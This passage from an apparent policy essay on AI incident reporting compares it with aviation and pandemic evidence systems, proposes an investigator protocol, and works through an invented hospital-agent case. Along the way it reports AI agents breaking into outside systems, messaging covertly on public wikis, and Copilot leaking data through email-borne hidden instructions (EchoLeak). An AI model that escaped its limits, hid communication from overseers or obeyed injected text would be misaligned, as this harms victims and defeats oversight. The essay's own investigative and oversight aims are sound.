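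The NTSB is also independent of the FAA, because the regulator may itself have contributed to an accident under investigation. After the Dulles crash, the board criticised the FAA for failing to clear up confusion over air traffic terms, even though it had known about the confusion for years. The FAA might have been slower to reach that conclusion in its own inquiry.

### Learning and accountability

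Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It describes each system by seven features: its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, whether harm has to have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, how far the reporter's identity is protected, and what happens after a report is made.

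The goal of a reporting system affects most of its other design choices. A system can aim at learning, so that others avoid the same failure, or at accountability, so that those responsible correct it or are penalized. A system for learning works best with voluntary reports, near misses and protected identities, while one for accountability needs compulsory reports, named companies and an authority that can act on the reports. Wei and Heim found few systems that try to do both, because people do not volunteer information to an agency that may fine them. They suggest a government with both goals may need more than one system.

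Each system can also reach different people. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes, including separate ones for pilots, dispatchers and technicians. Studies of collisions between aircraft and wildlife show that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and gave further details on another 7% that others had reported. The FAA now receives reports of an estimated 91% of these collisions. Knowledge of AI incidents is similarly scattered. Hugging Face, Philadelphia's police and the volunteers who found the German wiki posts all held evidence that the developer had not published.

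*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had already proposed combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reporting. In that scheme, Moran's bill would supply the compulsory reports and H.R. 9333 the voluntary ones, but Congress could pass either bill without the other.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief responds directly to the incidents of 2026. Its author, Zaheed Kara, recommends that governments:

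1. **Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.** Companies would have to report failures before anyone was hurt.
2. **Include training, testing and internal use.** Most of the year's known break-ins happened during tests of models, some of which the public could not use.
3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** At present, outsiders investigate only if a company lets them in.
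4. **Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something.** Hugging Face knew on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but the public did not learn for another five days that they were OpenAI's.
5. **Specify which data developers must preserve.** OpenAI's rebuilding of an internal system on 6 July erased messages between its agents, though copies of some may survive.
6. **Test safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports.**
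7. **Require a plan to fix each failure, check that the company carries it out, and share the lessons with other developers.**

The third and sixth recommendations are difficult to combine in one agency, because a company will hesitate to send a candid early report if the same officials can use it to open an investigation. Aviation's solution would be to protect reports of near misses but not of serious incidents, and to have separate bodies collect reports and investigate. This requires a clear boundary between near misses and serious incidents, which the October guidance doesn't yet provide because it has no severity scale.

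One kind of safe harbour would stop the regulator from fining a company over what it reported, but it would not protect the company from private lawsuits, which may worry companies more. Another would keep the report itself out of court but leave the logs and other facts available, as US law does with NTSB reports. The second seems better suited to AI, since people harmed by an incident could still sue. Either should exclude companies that knew about a danger and carried on. Otherwise a company could ignore months of warnings and gain protection by reporting just before the facts came out.

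### The case for a federal investigator

An investigator with the NTSB's powers could have avoided several limits of the Hugging Face inquiry. METR and Redwood had to agree their questions with OpenAI and could not examine its safeguards. A federal body could choose its own questions, demand the logs from May and June, and criticise the company without fear of not being invited back. A bill covered by the news site CyberScoop would create a federal body to investigate hacks by AI.

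Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations such as METR and Redwood, and ask why the companies don't hire established cybersecurity firms. These firms have more experience of break-ins, but the AI companies would be paying them and could still set the terms. They may also know less about why a model behaved as it did. The case for a public investigator rests on its legal power to get evidence, which neither kind of private organisation has.

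Opponents can object that compulsory reporting and investigation would burden developers, though how much depends mainly on the threshold. To limit the burden, Moran's bill would have the Commerce Department consult the industry, and the FRONTIER Act has lighter rules for smaller developers. For the largest companies, a short report within a week is a modest demand, especially since they already investigate serious incidents themselves. A full investigation is far more burdensome, so it makes sense only for a few cases.

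A related objection is that companies may report too much. According to Johnson, many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred in the summer of 2026. If each one produced a report, officials could overlook the few that mattered. Penalties could make over-reporting worse. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, Moran's bill sets penalties of up to $2 million per violation and treats each further day as a separate offence. Suppose a report costs $20,000 to prepare (an invented figure). A company that expects the government to discover any omission then saves money by reporting every event with more than a 1% chance of qualifying, because 1% of a single day's maximum penalty is $20,000.

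If the government has only a 5% chance of discovering the omission, that threshold rises to 20%. The same penalty could produce too many reports of events that outsiders can see and too few of those that happen entirely inside a company. Audits of companies' logs could reduce this imbalance by making hidden events easier to discover, but a higher fine would not fix it. Officials could handle the volume of reports by asking for a short standard form for every incident and investigating only the worst.

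Liability, which already discourages companies from writing candid reports, is harder to resolve. A safe harbour reduces the problem, but each protection also takes something from people who may have been harmed. Aviation strikes this balance under conditions that AI does not yet share, because airlines cannot hide a plane crash. The argument for protecting a company that reports is stronger when only the developer knows about an AI incident, since the injured party might otherwise never learn of it.

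Moran's bill would protect reports from public disclosure, which could undo much of the benefit of reporting. There are good reasons to withhold a description of an unrepaired weakness or the name of a victim. But if reports stay secret permanently, other developers cannot learn from them and outsiders cannot tell whether the government acted. NASA avoids this problem by publishing reports without names, which works because there are so many pilots. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a detailed account could identify the developer even without naming it.

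## What transfers to AI, and what would have to be prepared

A law can make a company report an incident, but somebody still has to check the report. RECOVERY's team could use a tested trial design and a national research network, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to negotiate even their questions after the event. The table compares the main cases on the five tests for fast evidence.

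| Case | In time? | Could outsiders examine the data? | Method fixed first? | Corrections visible? | Free of a motive to protect itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 preprints | Often weeks before a journal | For many papers | Mainly in registered trials | Often hard to find | Depended on the authors |
| University and volunteer dashboards | Daily | Yes | No, official definitions kept changing | Yes, in public notes | Yes |
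| Surgisphere's Lancet paper | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, after outside pressure | No |
| Pango lineages | Within days | Yes, if registered | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| RECOVERY | Within three months | An independent committee could | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| World Weather Attribution | Days or weeks | Largely | General method only | Yes, if a journal version follows | Mostly, but it chooses the events |
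| AI incident databases | Often months late | News reports, not logs | Rules still changing | Sometimes | Mostly |
| Hugging Face inquiry | Six weeks after the attack | Three investigators could | Questions only, after the attack | Yes, in the final report | Partly |
| AI companies' failure reports | Days to months | Rarely | No | Usually, in later reports | No |

RECOVERY did well even though only an independent committee could see each drug's results while the trial was running. AI companies have good reasons to withhold some logs, so such a committee suits them better than a public dashboard. The AI cases do worst on access to data and on settling the method beforehand. Some company reports appeared within days, so greater speed alone would not have made them much more trustworthy.

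### Logs that only one company has

Many laboratories could take their own samples of the coronavirus and compare genomes to catch each other's errors. But usually only the company that ran an AI agent has its full logs, and if the model is unreleased, that company may be the only one that has it.

Outsiders can gather some evidence themselves, because an agent leaves traces in any outside system it reaches. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. Outside researchers also found OpenAI's agents exchanging messages on public wikis, which Willison (2026) described as another accidental cyberattack. This evidence can show what an agent did and when, but seldom why, and outsiders won't have it if the agent stays within the company's systems.

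Researchers also had less access to medical data than to the virus. Only Surgisphere had its patient records, and The Lancet retracted the paper based on them when the company refused an audit. A regulator can likewise reject an explanation that a company will not support with logs, but it still has to decide, without those logs, whether the system is safe to run.

### Repeating a result after the model has changed

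An investigator may find that the model no longer exists in the form that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that a company may update or retire a model without telling investigators. They call for a verifiable, time-stamped record that links each observed behaviour to the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents behind it. There is no standard way to produce such a record yet.

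If the company keeps the model, though, investigators can do something that epidemiologists and climate scientists cannot. They can restart the same system from the same point many times. Suppose a model attacks an outside system in a fraction *p* of restarts. The chance of seeing at least one attack in *n* independent restarts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an attack occurs in 30% of runs, a single run would miss it 70% of the time, but nine restarts give a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in 1% of runs, investigators need 299 restarts for a 95% chance. Anthropic's experiments on its own break-ins showed the value of restarting, because the model that had stopped by itself usually continued when researchers restarted it.

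To restart a model and study how it behaved, investigators also need its tools, the documents it retrieved and a record of the random choices in its output, because its behaviour can depend on all of these. They must also have permission to run the model. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model from the Hugging Face attack. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could study the model's behaviour only through records.

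### When the company under investigation holds the evidence

Airlines, like AI companies, hold much of the evidence about their own accidents, but crash investigators have legal powers and an airline cannot hide a crash. People investigating an AI incident may lack such powers, and the company may be able to hide the incident.

Companies can bring in outsiders voluntarily. Early in its response, OpenAI began working with advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the attack. This partly answers critics who asked why AI companies do not use established security firms. But advisers who help a company with its response do not necessarily control what the public learns.

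A company could reduce the problem before an incident by copying its logs to storage that it cannot alter. An outside body could detect any later change without reading the logs, by holding a digital fingerprint of each file. Fingerprints cannot reveal events that the company never logged, so somebody also has to specify what to record.

### Evidence to keep

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and work out what evidence an investigator would need. The cause may lie in the system, such as its training data or the code that connects the model to its tools, or in the context, such as a vague task or a web page with hidden instructions. It may also be what they call a cognitive error, in which the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a good plan incorrectly. They use the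 term without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

They recommend putting some of the evidence in the incident report and keeping the rest for investigators who ask for it.

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts that do not identify users | Every input and output of the model and its surrounding code, including written reasoning, with times |
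| System documentation | Exact model and system version, public documents, settings that are not sensitive | Training and design details, a log of changes, and secure access to the same version if the incident is serious enough |
| Tool information | Each tool, its version and what it let the agent do | How the agent gained access, what it attempted, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

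Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness but did not explain in its public notices why the assistant had complied. It might have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or recognised the text as suspicious and followed it anyway. Each explanation would require a different fix. The model's written reasoning might show which is right, although this does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

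Missing details can delay an investigation by days. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run but none for individual actions. Wijk's team had to estimate when each action happened, and checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Many transcripts also had gaps, often because a reset of the agent's workspace had wiped its recent activity.

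Companies also need to keep logs long enough for investigators to use them. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. A 30-day limit on its test records would have erased the evidence of the January break-in that its staff discovered in August. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that a company extends when an investigation begins, and longer periods for risky uses, such as agents that can spend a customer's money. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps nothing. These agreements protect privacy but may make a full investigation impossible, which is a reason to limit who can have them.

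Some evidence disappears much sooner. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how fast it disappears, starting with the contents of the chips that run the model, which may be lost before a single request finishes. The full text given to the model is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logs it. Training data and the model last longest, but victims and regulators are the least likely to have them. A protocol should therefore have the victim save its own logs on the first day, before asking the developer for anything.

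### Counting ordinary use

Investigators can sometimes explain one incident without knowing how often people use the system, but they need that figure to tell whether the system is becoming safer. The news-based record of self-driving incidents agreed with California's official reports barely more often than chance. Abraham and colleagues found that its mean reporting delay was 170 days, long enough for a company to have replaced the software.

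A useful denominator for AI agents would be the number of runs per month, broken down by model version and by what the agent could do, such as browse the internet, send payments or change files. The number of users would be a poor substitute because one customer may run an agent once and another may run it 10,000 times a day.

Companies may object that these figures reveal commercial secrets. A regulator could publish them in broad ranges, since a tenfold increase can be seen even in rates that are wrong by a factor of two. Companies have already shared such information privately. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used them.

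### Investigators and their protocol

METR had that access before the Hugging Face attack, but for a general study of risk. To study the attack, METR and Redwood had to negotiate a separate agreement with OpenAI, which they did not reach until 16 days after Hugging Face cut off the agents.

A standing agreement could settle in advance which events start an investigation, which records the investigators receive, what the company may redact, and who resolves disputes. It should also cover computing power. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over their three visits, an increase they needed to get through the transcripts. A company could still break such an agreement, so legal powers would remain necessary for the worst cases.

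The investigators would also need a method that other specialists had reviewed, like those of RECOVERY and World Weather Attribution. Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer a first version, in which the investigator establishes what access is available, collects the evidence that will disappear soonest, preserves it, analyses it and reports each finding with a level of confidence. They have not tested this method on a collection of real investigations. A team could test it on old incidents whose causes are known, without telling the analysts those causes.

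Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can examine the model and its training data, and traces the fault with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm that uses the assistant has only its own logs and reaches a finding with medium confidence. A regulator that sees only the outputs has low confidence in any cause.

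Access alone should not determine the label, though. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still withdrew its first explanation of the break-ins. A better rule would also consider how investigators tested a finding and whether anyone independent had repeated the test. Like the weather protocol, the method should let investigators conclude that nobody can yet determine the cause.

### A public record of provisional findings

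Early findings need a public place where readers can see how they change. OpenAI's statement of 21 July has dated notes at the top for the updates of 29 July and 26 August. That is better than silent editing, but a company should not keep the only record of its own failure. An independent site could give each finding a number, a date and a confidence label, and keep withdrawn findings visible with the reason for their withdrawal.

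European officials already expect incident reports to develop in stages. Sidhu and colleagues note that under the European Commission's template, the first report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report gives the definitive cause. They also note that the template does not define an incident's "end date", which could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A public record should define its dates and mark each one as known, estimated or unknown.

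### Paying for quiet years

Funding for such work tends to come after a disaster. Before 2020, researchers struggled to interest hospitals in trials designed for the next pandemic. The COVID Tracking Project began with volunteers. The Hugging Face inquiry used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, so five such investigations a year would cost about $2 million before salaries and security.

A government could pay for this itself or charge the largest developers a yearly fee, whether or not they have an incident. An independent body should distribute the money, so that investigators don't depend on the goodwill of a company they may investigate next. In years without a major failure, when critics may call a permanent team wasteful, it could investigate near misses, test its protocol and check companies' usage figures. Without that practice, it would probably be slow when an emergency came.

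### An invented incident, from the first day to the third month

The following example is invented. Sixty hospitals use an AI agent to manage appointments. On a Monday morning, one hospital discovers that 60 patients have received cancellations that no staff member requested. Three days earlier, the developer updated the agent at 31 of the hospitals, including this one.

The investigators label each finding high, medium or low confidence. High means two separately kept records agree or a second team has repeated the test. Medium means the investigators have examined the records but another explanation remains plausible. Low means the finding rests on one party's word or on the timing of events.

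| Time | Published finding | Confidence | Who may correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Sixty patients at one hospital received unrequested cancellations | High | Investigators, using evidence from the hospital or patients |
| First day | The developer suspects the hospital's booking software | Low | The developer or the investigators |
| First day | The update may be responsible | Low | Investigators |
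| First week | The agent sent the cancellations, and the booking software worked normally | High | Investigators, using evidence from anyone |
| First week | The new version makes this error about 15 times as often as the old one, later corrected to 12 | Medium | Investigators, using evidence from anyone |
| Third month | The update caused the errors in combination with an instruction to prevent double bookings | High | A review panel that took no part in the investigation |
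| Third month | Nobody knows why training produced this behaviour | – | The same panel |

On the first day, the hospitals have to decide whether to stop the agent from cancelling appointments. If they stop it and it is sound, staff do some unnecessary work. Suppose that letting a faulty agent continue would do 19 times as much harm. The hospitals should then stop the cancellations if the chance of a fault is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. A low-confidence suspicion is enough, because they can easily restore the permission later.

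During the first week, the investigators compare the agent's logs with the hospitals' booking records. They withdraw the developer's explanation but leave it on the site, marked as wrong. They then calculate the rate of wrong cancellations using usage figures the developer already collects. The new version made wrong cancellations in 96 of 48,000 sessions (2 per 1,000) and the old version in 6 of 45,000 (0.13 per 1,000), a ratio of 15.

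Two days later, a hospital reports that its own staff made 20 of the cancellations attributed to the new version. The investigators check every other case in both groups and find no more mistakes. They publish a corrected count of 76, which lowers the ratio to about 12. The finding stays at medium confidence because the hospitals that received the update first may differ from the others. The developer can attach a reply to any finding but cannot edit the finding or its label.

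By the third month, the investigators have restarted each of 40 sessions that went wrong five times in a copy of the booking system. The new version makes a wrong cancellation in 58 of 200 restarts, and the old version in 3. When the investigators remove the instruction about double bookings, the new version makes one in 6. A second team gets similar results, so the label rises to high. The new version's 29% error rate applies only to sessions chosen because they had already failed, and the public record should warn readers that it is not the rate in ordinary use.

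### What openness cost the NTSB

This proposal would give more people access to sensitive records and put more material on public websites. An investigator can easily publish more than it intends, as the NTSB discovered in May 2026. It released thousands of pages of evidence at a public hearing on UPS flight 2976, which had crashed after take-off in Louisville, Kentucky, the previous November, killing 15 people. KRDO reported that the evidence included a transcript of the cockpit recording and a spectrogram, an image that shows how the frequencies in a sound change over time.

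The investigators had made such images to identify a high-pitched ringing that began at takeoff. Federal law prohibits the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio. Scott Manley, an engineer who makes videos about flight, suggested on Twitter that the image contained enough information to reconstruct the sound. One of his followers, who said he knew nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes with AI tools, according to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*. He kept the result private, but others posted their own reconstructions.

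In response, the NTSB took its entire docket system offline, which closed the public files of thousands of investigations. The agency said in *Docket Status* that it needed to find out how far the problem extended. It later restored most of the files, but 41 were still under review when Michigan Public reported the story.

AI investigators could make a similar mistake with redacted logs. A skilled reader might use a summary of an agent's actions to find an unrepaired weakness or identify a user. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered personal information from data that others had tried to anonymise. Investigators should therefore pay someone to try to reconstruct the redacted material before they release a file. They should also store each investigation separately, so that a mistake in one does not close all the others.

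### METR's own near misses

Attackers may also go after the investigators. On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, someone stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of METR's free credits over three weeks. A researcher had put the key on a personal server, where a flaw in an app written with AI had switched off the login. METR did not notice the extra use because its own tests already used so many credits and it was not paying for them.

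The other incident, in May, came closer to exposing companies' secrets. While attackers were probing METR's public systems, a bug in its website for viewing transcripts made unpublished test data accessible. The database was supposed to hold only data from models that were not sensitive, but it also held some sensitive data by mistake. METR took the site's query service down during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher then found the bug and reported it privately, and METR paid a reward.

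METR found no evidence that the attackers had reached the sensitive data. It investigated itself with help from a hired security firm, so its account deserves the same caution as an AI company's account of its own incident. Still, METR has little reason to invent embarrassing details, such as having restored the faulty service. It has since separated its public websites from its internal systems and hired a head of security. An investigator that receives logs from more companies would need to spend more on protecting them.

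The private report also prevented a leak like the NTSB's. Manley later said that he should have contacted the NTSB instead of speculating in public. An AI investigator should have a well-publicised way for people to report such problems to it, with rewards for those who do.

### Different access for different people

Tiered access would limit these risks by giving each group only the records it needs. METR already sorts its data into four levels: published material, unpublished results from public models, data from private models or their hidden reasoning, and highly sensitive information such as training methods and release dates. It protects the last two most strictly.

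In the hospital example, the public could see the findings, the counts and the analysis code. Registered researchers could apply to use the session logs with patients' details removed. The investigators and the second team could read the complete logs and restart the model, but only on the developer's premises. Wijk's team worked on OpenAI's premises in much the same way. Keeping the records on the developer's premises leaves less for an attacker to steal from the investigators, but it also gives the developer some control over the investigators' work.

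Tiers fail if someone puts a file in the wrong one, as METR did. They also exclude people who might notice what the experts miss. Jack Lawrence, a student, exposed the problems in the ivermectin trial because he could open its data file, and he might not have had access under a system that admitted only established researchers. Registration should therefore require proof of identity and a promise to follow the rules, not academic rank. For the most sensitive records, the second team can do some of the checking that a wider group would otherwise do. It should choose its own methods, because a team that runs the same code on the same files would probably repeat any mistake in the code.

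Whoever controls the access tiers can also shut out critics. GISAID's rules persuaded laboratories to share virus genomes, but GISAID also suspended some scientists' access in a dispute over how they had used its data. An AI company would have a stronger motive to exclude critics, since their research might show that the company was at fault. A body independent of both the company and the investigators should decide who gets access, give written reasons for each refusal and hear appeals within days.
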